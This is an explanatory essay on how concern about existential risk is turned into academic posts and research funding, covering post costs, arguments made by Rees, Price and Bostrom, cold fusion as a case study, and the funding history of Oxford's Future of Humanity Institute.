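# How Concern About Existential Risk Becomes Research Funding and Academic Posts

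## Experts' time, paid posts and where the money comes from

Existential risk research is the academic study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Some of these events are natural, such as a large asteroid impact or a supervolcano eruption, but the field concentrates on dangers from new technologies such as artificial intelligence and synthetic biology. The field is small and young. A few university centres, including ones at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, have done much of the work, and philanthropists have funded a large part of it. Far more academics have said that these risks deserve study than have held paid posts to study them.

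### What counts as an existential risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible, but Bostrom classed it as "endurable" rather than existential because humanity could eventually recover.

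The US Congress used a narrower definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The Act, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A collapse that left some survivors but no hope of recovery would therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not the Act's. Extinction alone is also an awkward test because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out early. Adrian Currie, in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, found no agreed definition and saw no pressing need for one, provided that each discussion is clear about its own. Bostrom's is more useful here because the research centres generally study both extinction and permanent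 collapse.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. The term includes every existential risk, but also risks that are not existential, such as a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people but leaves civilisation standing. The wider term can matter when a centre seeks funding, because a funder who doubts stories about extinction may still pay for work on pandemics.

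### Why a professor's concern rarely becomes a research programme

Expert attention is the time and public support that established academics give to a subject beside their main work, such as signing an open letter or sitting on an advisory board. Research capacity is the paid working time available for the subject. A subject can have plenty of expert attention but almost no research capacity. Universities measure working time in full-time equivalents (FTE). In an example from Imperial College London's *Introduction to Costing and Pricing*, an employee who spends half of their working time on a project for twelve months counts as 0.5 FTE for that period.

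Part of the explanation is that a professor's week is already full. Teaching, examining and supervision take up much of it, and the rest goes to research that the professor promised in order to win grants. A biologist with three years of funding to study one protein cannot use the money to study engineered pandemics instead, even after becoming concerned about them.

A new subject therefore needs a new grant, and Currie, a philosopher then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks the grant system works against new subjects. He builds on the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who argued that scientists lost some of their freedom to challenge orthodoxy after the Second World War, when states began to fund academic science through peer-reviewed proposals. Reviewers tend to favour questions that their community already considers legitimate. They also want goals fixed in advance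 and a fair prospect of results, which is hard to offer when the event being studied has never happened and there are no data on it. The head of a large laboratory has another reason to be careful, because a failed gamble would also damage the careers of junior staff.

Those junior staff need jobs. Currie cites a 2017 editorial in *Nature* about a survey of more than 5,000 early-career scientists. Three quarters of them intended to stay in science, yet only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students would get a permanent staff post at a university. With these odds, a student who wants a post in physics does well to write a thesis that a hiring committee will recognise as physics. Journals add to the pressure because the most prestigious ones mostly publish work central to a single discipline. A paper that draws on several disciplines tends to appear somewhere less prestigious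 and counts for less when its author applies for a post or a grant.

Scientists may also risk their reputations. Currie borrows the term "reputation trap" from the philosopher Huw Price to describe how a respectable scientist can lose standing merely by considering a radical idea with an open mind. Scientists who work on a suspect technology are in a worse position, since public worry about its dangers can drive away money and recruits. Some scientists may also find the subject unappealing. In *Global catastrophic risk and the drivers of scientist attitudes towards policy*, Hyams (2022) analysed interviews with leading researchers in AI and biotechnology. Themes included career incentives and an "engineering mindset", the high value that many of the researchers put on interesting research about the physical world for its own sake.

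Currie calls his argument informal and allows that there are glaring exceptions. He also worked in the field and had an obvious interest in the conclusion. His own career only partly fits the argument. In *Meet the researcher Adrian Currie*, an interview for the Cambridge humanities centre CRASSH, he said he was leaving for a lectureship in sociology, philosophy and anthropology at Exeter. Work on existential risk had evidently not shut him out of a mainstream department, though he had also written a book about how scientists reconstruct the deep past, a subject that philosophers of science readily accept as part of their field. Still, supporters of separate institutes cite the obstacles he describes among their reasons for wanting them.

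### Kinds of post

Research posts differ in cost and in how freely the holder can choose a topic. The costs below use 2025–26 rates. The doctoral figure adds the stipend and the home student's fee in the University of Reading's *Pricing policy*. The other figures come from the University of Oxford's *Salary Scales* and show the university's total cost for an employee, including its tax and pension contributions. The University of Oxford (2026) tells applicants for one of its fellowship schemes to budget for this total, not just the salary.

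| Post | How long it lasts | Yearly cost before overheads |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | Three or four years | £25,786 |
| Postdoctoral researcher (grade 7) | Usually as long as the grant | £50,501 to £61,363 |
| Senior fixed-term fellow (grade 10) | As long as the fellowship | £84,187 to £97,321 |
| Permanent lecturer (at Oxford, an associate professor) | No end date | £74,994 to £100,189 |
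| Professor, who may hold an endowed chair | No end date | £105,959 at the one point listed |

A doctoral student is the cheapest of these but is still learning to do research and needs a supervisor. A postdoctoral researcher, or postdoc, has a doctorate and can work full time, usually on a question someone else has set. The University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026), an example from an ordinary field, describes a full-time post paying £33,002 to £46,049 in a named professor's laboratory, working on that laboratory's research into human embryo development. A fellow generally pursues their own research programme for the length of the fellowship.

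Permanent lecturers have more freedom in what they study. But the university pays them from its general income, and their department has normally hired them to teach its discipline. A donor who wants a lecturer in existential risk has to persuade a department that it needs one. An endowed chair avoids part of this difficulty, because returns on invested capital fund the professor's salary and the donor can agree the chair's subject with the university at the start.

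### Kinds of money

Seed funding is a first, usually small sum. It can pay for a part-time organiser, a few workshops and the months needed to write larger applications, but seldom for a team of researchers. A project grant pays for a specified piece of work between two dates. This works well for employing a postdoc but is poorly suited to exploratory research, since the applicant has to know the question beforehand. Centre grants are larger and pay for a group over several years, typically with a director and an administrator, and they leave more room to change topic.

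An unrestricted gift is money that a centre may spend on anything within its purpose. It can pay a researcher between grants or fund a subject that no review panel would approve, so a director may prefer it to a larger sum with conditions. Grants and gifts of this kind are soft money, which means that the posts they fund end when the money runs out. An endowment lasts because the centre spends only the return on it.

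Grants can also pay for time that a professor already has. The University of Cambridge says in a briefing note on overheads that applicants should charge a centrally funded lead researcher's time to the grant. This reimburses the university but does not by itself free any of the professor's time. A buyout does so only if the department uses the money to have someone else take over the professor's teaching or other duties.

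Overheads are the part of a grant that covers shared university costs. They consist of estates costs (premises, utilities, cleaning and security) and indirect costs, which include libraries, central computing and the personnel and finance offices. According to the University of Strathclyde's *Estates & indirect rates*, a university divides its yearly research costs under each heading by its number of full-time-equivalent (FTE) researchers, then charges every project the resulting rate for each FTE it uses. Among staff, only academics and researchers count, so a centre's events manager adds a salary to the budget but no overheads. Doctoral students count in part. Imperial College London weights each at 0.2 of a researcher for indirect costs and 0.5 for office space.

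### An illustration: ten professors and three postdocs

Suppose ten professors become worried about existential risk and each gives it 2% of their working time. That is 45 minutes of Oxford's 37.5-hour full-time week. Together they supply 7.5 hours a week, which is one working day, or 0.2 FTE. No donor pays for this time, because the university already pays their salaries.

Now suppose a donor hires three full-time postdocs instead. The table combines Oxford's grade 7 costs with the lower and upper quartiles of British universities' overhead rates per full-time equivalent for 2025–26. The rates come from *Funding assurance programme* (2025) by UKRI, the United Kingdom's main public funder of research.

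| Yearly cost | Lower figure | Upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, tax and pension | £50,501 | £61,363 |
| Indirect costs | £57,503 | £68,839 |
| Office space | £7,328 | £11,707 |
| One postdoc | £115,332 | £141,909 |
| Three postdocs | £345,996 | £425,727 |

The postdocs supply 3 FTE, fifteen times as much as the professors, and matching them would take 150 professors at 2% each. A three-year programme would cost between £1.04 million and £1.28 million at constant prices, with more than half going on overheads. Many grants pay less than this full cost, and the university has to find the difference. *Understanding low levels of FEC cost recovery on UKRI grants* (Vorley, Roper and Nelles, 2025) examines why this happens with Britain's public research money. If a donor paid only employment costs and the university absorbed all the overheads, the donor would pay £151,503 a year at the lower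 estimate.

The pay rates date from August 2025 but were still in force a year later. The University of Oxford's *Main Salary and grading structure with effect from 1 April 2026* (2026) left grade 7 unchanged. In May the employers' association, UCEA (2026), offered a rise of 2% from August, which union members rejected. UCEA's chief executive said in Times Higher Education's *Pay rises in UK universities on hold as unions consider strikes* that staff would get no increase until the pay round ended. A 2% rise would add about £1,000 a year to the cost of a postdoc at the bottom of the grade, which would hardly change the comparison.

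### Why permanence is expensive

To pay for a post indefinitely, a donor has to give enough capital for the yearly return to cover it. Take a chair that costs £150,000 a year, again as an illustration. That would pay for a professor at Oxford's listed point and leave about £44,000 towards overheads and research expenses. If the university draws 4% of the capital each year, the sum it needs is

£150,000 ÷ 0.04 = £3,750,000.

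The draw has to stay well below the total return, because costs rise. The University of Oxford assumes general inflation of 2.5% for costs other than pay in its *Budget Assumptions 2026/27* (2026). If the chair's costs rose at that rate, the fund would have to earn 6.5% a year so that it could spend 4% and reinvest 2.5%. On £3.75 million that is a return of £243,750, of which £150,000 pays for the chair and £93,750 stays in the fund. A more cautious draw of 3% would raise the price of the same chair to £5 million.

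The same £3.75 million, spent down without investment return, would employ the three postdocs for about nine to eleven years. A donor who expects the next decade to matter most has good reason to prefer the postdocs. But a chair can continue after donors' interests change, and its holder, unlike postdocs on short contracts, can spend years on one problem without looking for another job. Endowing all three postdoc posts would take about £8.65 million, assuming the lower cost and a 4% annual draw.

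FTE measures hours, but an hour of a well-known professor's time can do things that an hour of a postdoc's cannot. The professor can send good doctoral students towards the subject, get a meeting with a minister or a foundation, and reassure a young researcher that the topic will not end a career. Currie cites the "Matthew effect", the tendency of eminent scientists to receive more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. A paper on extinction is therefore likely to be better received with a famous name on it. But ten separate periods of 45 minutes are less useful than one person's whole day for learning an unfamiliar literature or building a model.

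Experts' time and paid posts work best together. Postdocs need a university department to employ them and approve their grants, and departments often want a permanent member of staff to lead an application. Without a professor to do this, postdocs may be unable to apply for the money that would renew their contracts.

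## The argument for a dedicated institute

A research institute can employ professors and full-time researchers together, but it costs money that a donor or a university could spend on something else. Its supporters therefore have to show more than that a global catastrophe would be terrible. A complete case needs six premises:

1. A catastrophe would do enormous harm.
2. The chance of one is small but not negligible.
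3. Too few researchers study the subject.
4. Research can lower the risk.
5. Academics who give the subject a few spare hours cannot do enough.
6. A university is the right place for a full-time team.

Advocates rarely spell out all six. Three prominent advocates are Bostrom, then at Oxford, and two Cambridge professors, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price. Rees and Price founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Between them, the three academics argue in some detail that the stakes are large, that small probabilities matter and that the subject has too few researchers. They support the claim that research lowers the risk with examples but little evidence, and they mostly assume that the work needs full-time staff. Price gives a specific reason for basing the work at a famous university.

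### Large stakes and small probabilities

Rees made his case in the journal *Science* in March 2013. In the article's opening paragraphs, which appear in CSER's *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013), he complained that people in rich countries fret about air crashes and possible carcinogens in food, and thought they should worry more about events that have never happened but could devastate the world if they happened even once. He allowed that some of the scenarios might be science fiction but argued that existential risks deserved "more serious study", which leaves open who should do it.

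In *The overlooked risks that threaten our world*, an interview for the World Economic Forum, Rees (2014) gave climate change as an example. He said people fixate on the middle projections of moderate warming, when the smaller chance of extreme warming should concern them more. He compared the reluctance to pay for protection to a householder's temptation to stop paying for insurance.

Behind the insurance comparison is a simple calculation. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. Then

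8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths per century,

or 80,000 a year. This is an average over many imagined centuries. In nearly all of them nobody dies this way, and in a few everybody does. The average makes it possible to compare extinction with hazards that kill some people every year. Rees used the same method for asteroids in the New Statesman (2014), and concluded that it would be worth spending a billion dollars a year to reduce the risk.

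The answer depends entirely on the probability:

| Chance per century | Expected deaths per century | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 80,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 800 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 8 |

These figures count only people alive at the time. Including future people makes them far larger. If 8 billion people would otherwise live in each of the next thousand centuries, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8 billion lives instead of 8 million. Some philosophers doubt that failing to create people harms anyone, but they can leave future people out and still consider 80,000 expected deaths a year a good reason to work on the risk.

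The 80,000 figure is not yet a reason to build a university centre, because it measures the size of the problem and not the number of deaths a centre would prevent. In Scientific American's *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, Rees said that CSER would justify its existence if it cut the probability of catastrophe by one part in a million. He could have meant lowering a 0.1% chance to 0.0999%, which would save 8,000 expected lives over the century, or removing a millionth of the existing risk, which would save only 8.

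The three-year programme with three postdocs would cost £1.04 million to £1.28 million. That is £130 to £160 per expected life saved if the expected number is 8,000, and £130,000 to £160,000 if it is 8. Nobody knows whether three postdocs could save either number. Rees was setting a standard for the centre, not estimating what it would achieve.

A donor might also find a better way to lower the same risk. Rees considers asteroids among the best understood natural dangers and supports Sentinel, a B612 Foundation project to find threatening ones. Most of a billion dollars a year for asteroids would go to telescopes and spacecraft, and very little would need to pass through a centre for existential risk.

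### Too few researchers

Bostrom supported the claim of neglect with a count of papers. According to *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, he reported in a 2013 essay that a Scopus database search had found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on "human extinction".

The comparison is memorable but crude. A paper on nuclear winter or engineered viruses may bear directly on human survival without containing the phrase "human extinction". A low count could also mean that researchers had looked at the subject and found little useful to say. The count is also from 2013. *Democratising Risk*, a critical essay on the field, describes considerable growth over about ten years and says that institutions working on existential risk have received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists. The pressures on grants and careers that Currie describes are still a reason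 to expect gaps, but a donor today would need to know which subjects lack researchers, and the count doesn't show that.

### What research and full-time staff would add

Rees thinks people are much more likely to prevent a disaster if they have imagined it beforehand. He takes an example from Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*. Before September 2001, almost nobody thought about hijackers flying airliners into buildings, so a student's suspicious behaviour at a flying school did not register as a warning. For this reason, Rees wanted CSER to draw up a register of new risks. As a more practical example, he says a pandemic becomes less likely if a Vietnamese farmer knows where to report a strange disease in his animals and the authorities know how to respond.

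Other examples from the same advocates are less encouraging. Rees admits that politicians have been slow to act on climate change even though the science is well established. He told Scientific American that rules on dangerous biotechnology would be as hard to enforce as the drug laws. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) recounts the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, which killed seven people. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had predicted a catastrophe six months before. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers first agreed, then gave way under pressure from NASA.

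Price tells the story to show what happens when people dismiss an unwelcome warning. It also shows the limits of research, because the engineers had already identified the danger and another study would have added little. They needed managers willing to stop the launch. Rees (2021), in *How easy would it be to snuff out humanity this century?*, blamed the poor preparation for Covid-19 on politicians and voters who think too little about other countries and the long term. If he is right, an institute has to influence governments as well as publish papers. Rees accepts this, and says that scientists have a duty to engage with politics and the public.

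Advocates give the least attention to the need for full-time staff. Rees told WNYC Studios that CSER was trying to gather people who could work out which risks were serious. Established professors could do much of that in a few meetings a year. Full-time researchers become more useful afterwards, when somebody has to spend months on a single entry in the register. Advocates could defend the need for full-time staff this way, but their best-known statements of the case don't discuss it.

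### Reputation as a reason for choosing a university

*Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) traces part of the plan for CSER to a conversation between Price and Rees in spring 2012. Price remarked that people regarded some of the subjects they hoped to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered, because a poor reputation might be keeping serious risks from getting the attention they deserved. They decided that the centre could act as a "reputational counterweight", using the good name of Cambridge and of the centre's eminent supporters to make neglected subjects more respectable. Researchers could then establish which subjects needed attention and which they could safely ignore.

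Price expects the first warnings about a new technology to come from the fringes of science, where they can easily fall into the reputation trap. He argues that the trap can sustain itself, because respectable scientists ignore new evidence on a disreputable subject, which keeps the subject disreputable.

The delay usually does limited harm. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were ridiculed for saying that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Patients presumably waited longer for good treatment, but scientists eventually accepted the claim, and Marshall and Warren won a Nobel prize. If the unpopular claim had been a warning about a new route to a pandemic, the same delay might have led to millions of deaths.

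Price borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who thinks that scientists, like everyone else, should consider the consequences of being wrong. An emergency room treats many patients as possible heart attack cases, although most turn out to be well, because missing a real one is so dangerous. A criminal court accepts the opposite error and lets some guilty people go to protect the innocent. Price wants scientists to handle warnings of catastrophe more like the emergency room.

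There was some mockery to overcome. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, collects press coverage of the Cambridge plan, with headlines about a "Terminator centre" and investigations into killer robots, and pictures of red-eyed robot heads. The project was to cover threats to human survival more generally. The university's name did not prevent this coverage and may even have made the story more attractive to editors.

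### Cold fusion as a test

Price's own test case is cold fusion, a possible source of energy rather than a danger. In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have produced nuclear fusion near room temperature, in palladium that had absorbed deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and cold fusion became a byword for bad science, but a small community kept working on it. Price thinks mainstream scientists were wrong to ignore this work, since the world badly needs clean energy and a few more experiments would have cost little.

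Price became interested in 2011, when a physicist friend joked about two surprising claims from Italy. A team of respected physicists had reported particles travelling faster than light, and Andrea Rossi, an engineer from Bologna, said he had a cold fusion reactor that produced useful amounts of heat. The friend trusted the physicists because of their standing. Price thought Rossi's claim was less improbable as physics, and they bet a dinner on it. The faster-than-light claim was soon found to be wrong because someone on the team had not tightened an optical lead.

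Rossi's prospects looked better for a while. In a 2015 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Price pointed to two favourable reports by Swedish and Italian physicists, a US patent and a long trial of a one-megawatt plant in Florida. He thought the field would soon enter the mainstream, though he did not call the evidence conclusive. The expert validating the trial reported that the plant had produced many times more energy than it consumed. Rossi's backer, Industrial Heat, did not believe the result and refused to pay an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, then settled out of court in 2017. Price went to a demonstration in Stockholm that November and came away with little confidence in the device. In March 2019 he conceded that Rossi had not delivered and that there was evidence of his dishonesty, especially towards Industrial Heat.

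Price had also made bets with several critics. He would win if, within three years, either Rossi or Robert Godes produced evidence that made substantial excess heat more likely than not. Godes's company, Brillouin Energy, was working on a device similar to Rossi's. Price thought Godes had produced such evidence, but the three judges, all physicists, disagreed, and Price lost in mid-2019. The winnings were to support research on existential risk.

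None of this changed Price's main conclusion, which was only that cold fusion was likely enough to deserve attention. He suggested 5% as a generous threshold. To show that cold fusion passed it, he cited a 2004 US Department of Energy review in which one of the 18 reviewers found the evidence completely convincing and a third of them found it at least somewhat convincing. But the share of reviewers who believe a claim is not the probability that the claim is true. Price's critics put the probability far below 5%, and his argument gives them no reason to change their minds unless they accept his reading of the experiments.

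Price compares scientists who dismissed cold fusion research with reckless drivers, who are at fault even if they hit nobody. He thinks the scientists acted wrongly whether or not cold fusion is real. It is fair to judge decisions by what people could have known at the time. But this also means that no later experiment could count against his verdict, which depends entirely on how likely the claim looked beforehand. His own record of judging such claims is poor. He misjudged Rossi and lost the bets, and by early 2022 he was at least 80% confident in the claims of a Japanese company, Clean Planet.

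He has better evidence that a famous name can make a subject safe to study. Google spent $10 million on cold fusion research at several institutions and found no sign of the effect Fleischmann and Pons had claimed. Its researchers still wrote in *Nature* in 2019 that looking again had been worth the risk. The chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory said the paper had prompted his group to start work on a topic once considered a "career ender". The European Union made two grants totalling about €9.7 million, and the published description of one mentions Google's experiments.

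Backing from a well-known organisation can give a controversial topic credibility, much as Price and Rees hoped, but in this case the backing came from Google, a technology company. The Navy team also thought that a government laboratory had a little more freedom to take on such a topic. Universities still did much of the work, with Google's money. This weakens the case for housing an institute at Cambridge, since other well-known organisations can provide credibility too.

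### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Rees told Scientific American that experts differ widely on the probabilities and effects of the risks that CSER studies. An obvious objection is that if nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, multiplying that chance by 8 billion gives a number that looks precise but has no basis.

*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) discusses how a hypothetical figure of 0.1% a year for human extinction reached readers of *The Atlantic* as though it were an estimate. Over a century, 0.1% a year gives a 9.5% chance of extinction, about 95 times the 1 in 1,000 in the earlier example. Even people close to a danger can offer only a judgement. In an essay on Edge, Rees recalls that President Kennedy at one stage put the odds of nuclear war "somewhere between one in three and even". There was no record of similar crises to check his estimate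 against.

Price replies that rough and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management. Doing nothing is also a choice, so decision-makers must use whatever judgements experts can give. For *Challenger*, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. It would have been foolish to ignore the engineers just because they lacked a large statistical trial.

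This is a good answer to someone who wants to wait for exact figures. It gives weaker support to the expected-loss calculation, because a disagreement as wide as NASA's could put the result anywhere from 800 to 800,000 expected deaths a year. A donor could reasonably fund a centre if the higher figure were right but prefer other causes if the lower one were. But such wide uncertainty is a reason for some research, provided that research can narrow the range.

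A related worry is "Pascal's mugging". If the possible harm is large enough, even an absurdly small probability seems to justify action, and anyone with a frightening story can demand money. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable and says the answer has to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. He adds that it does not apply to AI, where the probabilities researchers claim are far from tiny. But he also suggests a very strict standard for AI, with a crude upper limit on acceptable risk set by the safety of commercial flights, about one serious accident in 10 million. By that standard a great many stories would qualify for attention, and an institute would need some other way to choose among them.

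### Better uses for the money

In 2016 the magazine *New Scientist* argued in an editorial that there was no compelling reason to think cold fusion would work, and that people with money to spare, rather than taxpayers, should take the risk. Price thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. A ship's captain, for example, needs good reason to believe there are no icebergs ahead, and does not wait for proof that there are some.

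Unlike a captain, who can slow down for every iceberg, a funder cannot pay for every unlikely project. Price treats investigating a mistaken idea as far less harmful than missing an important one. He may be right about a single project, but if funders applied the same rule to hundreds of improbable ideas, the bill would be large, and the money would have to come from research with better prospects.

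The same dispute has arisen over AI. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks today. Price answers that governments have to deal with both present and future risks, and that decisions made now may limit what they can do later. He admits that time and money are finite, and recommends studying near and distant risks together to avoid wasteful specialisation. That could favour an institute with a broad remit, but it does not help a donor with one sum to give choose between a new centre and a charity with proven results.

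### Prestige and bad ideas

A university's reputation can lend credibility to a mistaken idea as easily as to a neglected one. The report of faster-than-light particles impressed Price's friend partly because it came from respectable scientists. Rossi gained credibility from the physicists who tested his reactor and from a respected investor. An institute set up to hear unpopular ideas will attract people with bad ones, and its staff may be slow to give up a subject their salaries depend on.

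Price agrees that science needs reputation as a form of quality control, and wants an exception only where wrongly dismissing an idea would do great harm. He and Rees also intended CSER to separate serious risks from fanciful ones. A centre that does this properly should sometimes announce that a feared danger is minor, even if that makes its next grant harder to win.

*Democratising Risk* calls for high standards because the field is ambitious, could affect many lives and attracts scholars who want to change the course of global society. A famous host university does not guarantee those standards, particularly when much of the money comes from a few donors, so outside scrutiny would help.

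### The costs of alarm

*Nature*'s editors also called narratives about existential risk from AI "fearmongering", and suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price replies that leading AI researchers, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley, share the concern, and that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss it so confidently. He may well be right, but even a sincere, well-informed warning can attract investors, so the editors' point about its effects needs a separate answer.

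In Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, Rees agrees with the psychologist Steven Pinker, a prominent optimist about human progress, that gains in health, life expectancy and literacy have made this a better time to live than any before. He does not expect this trend to protect anyone from a new class of unlikely but hugely disruptive events, especially from biotechnology and cyberattacks. He says people have grown complacent because such events have not happened yet. Past progress is weak evidence about dangers that did not exist before, but the lack of precedent also makes it hard for Rees to show that they are likely.

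*Endgame Philosophy* raises a more political worry. Drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, it warns that attempts to remove existential risk permanently by making people predictable and controllable follow the kind of reasoning that leads to genocide. It prefers durable public institutions and shared long-term projects. The warning is a serious objection to anyone who would accept extreme coercion for the sake of survival. It is a much weaker objection to a few researchers compiling a register of risks, who might even count as the kind of institution Arendt had in mind.

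Communication is a more everyday difficulty. According to *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, people tend to exaggerate an unlikely disaster when it outrages them and dismiss it when it does not. An institute that needs public support therefore has a motive to provoke some outrage. It could publish its work without seeking publicity, but fewer donors and ministers would hear of it.

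## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

When Price and Rees began planning a centre at Cambridge in 2012, Bostrom had been running one at Oxford for more than six years. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened in 2005 with enough money for three years and lasted until 2024. It started with a director and three researchers and had about 40 staff at its peak. Its host department, the Faculty of Philosophy, stopped it from hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew its last contracts. Lack of money did not end the institute, since a large part of its biggest grant was still unspent then.

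People who worked at FHI have supplied most of its history. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives the fullest account of its research and funding. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who worked at FHI from January 2006 until it closed, warns that his report is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough relies mainly on interviews with former staff in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) and in a longer book chapter, *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025). The chair of the faculty declined to comment, and the university sent Ough only a short statement.

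### James Martin's gift

Bostrom came to the Faculty of Philosophy as a postdoctoral fellow in the early 2000s. He had already come across James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who had written more than 100 books and lived on a private island in Bermuda. Bostrom learned from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, that Martin planned to pay for research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom took his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors.

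FHI staff tell a livelier version, in which the university liked to seat major donors beside interesting academics at dinner, and Bostrom won Martin over by talking earnestly about existential risk and transhumanism, the project of radically improving human bodies and minds. Ough says the anecdote is second-hand. Martin died in 2013, and Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when, but says there was no single turning point. There is no good evidence that a dinner led to the institute, though the two men may well have dined together.

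Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) reported that Martin gave £60 million ($100 million) in June 2005 for an interdisciplinary research school. Later accounts give a higher figure, and Ough puts the gift at more than £70 million. The difference may come from money Martin gave later. In 2009, according to the Oxford Martin School, he offered $50 million to match gifts from other donors, and the student newspaper Cherwell reported after his death that he had given Oxford far more than £100 million altogether. On either figure, the 2005 gift was the largest the university had ever received.

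FHI received very little of Martin's original gift to the school. Sandberg puts the school's first grant to FHI and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. That total would be about 2% of the gift if all the money came from it. Martin also spoke up for FHI when he visited Oxford and came to its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. His school brought together researchers from different faculties and paid for some work with policymakers.

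Bostrom used the first grant to look for people who could work on questions with no established method. Sandberg recalls in a personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), that his interviewers liked his knowledge of several disciplines and his ability to design web pages, a skill then unheard of among Oxford's philosophers.

### Research to pay the bills

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. FHI worked on ways to improve people's mental abilities, together with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, its neighbour in Littlegate House. The EU wanted agreed results by agreed dates. Staff delivered them and spent the rest of their time on questions that interested them more. Bostrom and Sandberg were lucky in the topic, since both had cared about it for years.

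FHI's small team felt pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. Faculty from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels and expected such papers from candidates too. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg concedes that some of this research may have done more to satisfy the grants than to advance the institute's purpose.

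He quotes an online comment describing the resulting trap. Without unrestricted money, FHI had to apply for academic grants, which required work on less important topics. Private donors might then see that work and decide the institute did not deserve their money.

FHI still did some of the work Bostrom had founded it to do. He and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection on dangers including asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology. Sandberg considers that year's conference a milestone because it brought together people who had been studying these dangers separately.

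### Larger grants with fewer conditions

FHI's income grew after 2011, and its funders gradually asked for less in return. The table combines the grants in Sandberg's report with Open Philanthropy's award of May 2020. Sandberg gives no amount for ENHANCE.

| Funder | Period | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's school at Oxford | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | Founding grant and extensions |
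| European Union | 2006–2008 | Not given | Ethics of human enhancement |
| Martin's school at Oxford | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Shared errors in insurers' risk models |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Donations |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million | AI safety research |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2 million | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
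| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million | Largely unrestricted support |
| Open Philanthropy | May 2020 | £1,298,023 | Hiring research scholars |

Amlin, which insured other insurance companies, brought FHI a problem. Much of the industry relied on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes, so a mistake in one could hurt many companies at once. FHI studied the danger and by 2015 had helped produce a way of scoring it. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and another Oxford group later took it over. The arrangement was a good deal for Amlin, but FHI spent several years on insurance research to keep the institute going.

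The 2015 money for AI safety came through the Future of Life Institute, a US charity concerned with dangers from powerful technology. It is probably the donation Ough attributes to Elon Musk, since FHI announced that July that Musk was funding research on safe AI at Oxford and Cambridge. Musk had publicly praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines far cleverer than people. The book began as one chapter of a broader study Bostrom started in 2009, and FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success. Musk's support also did lasting harm to FHI's reputation. When the institute closed, *The Guardian* named him in its headline on the basis of one donation.

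Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, became by far the largest funder. It drew its ideas from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose where giving and work do the most good. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, worked at FHI.

In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI a single grant worth more than three times the total from Martin's school, Amlin and private donors between 2005 and 2016, which was about £4.2 million. The grant was at the time the largest in the faculty's history, and it let FHI choose most of the research. Staff set up their own teams on subjects such as biological risks and population ethics, and by 2019 the institute was running out of office space. An AI governance team, started in 2017, eventually became the largest.

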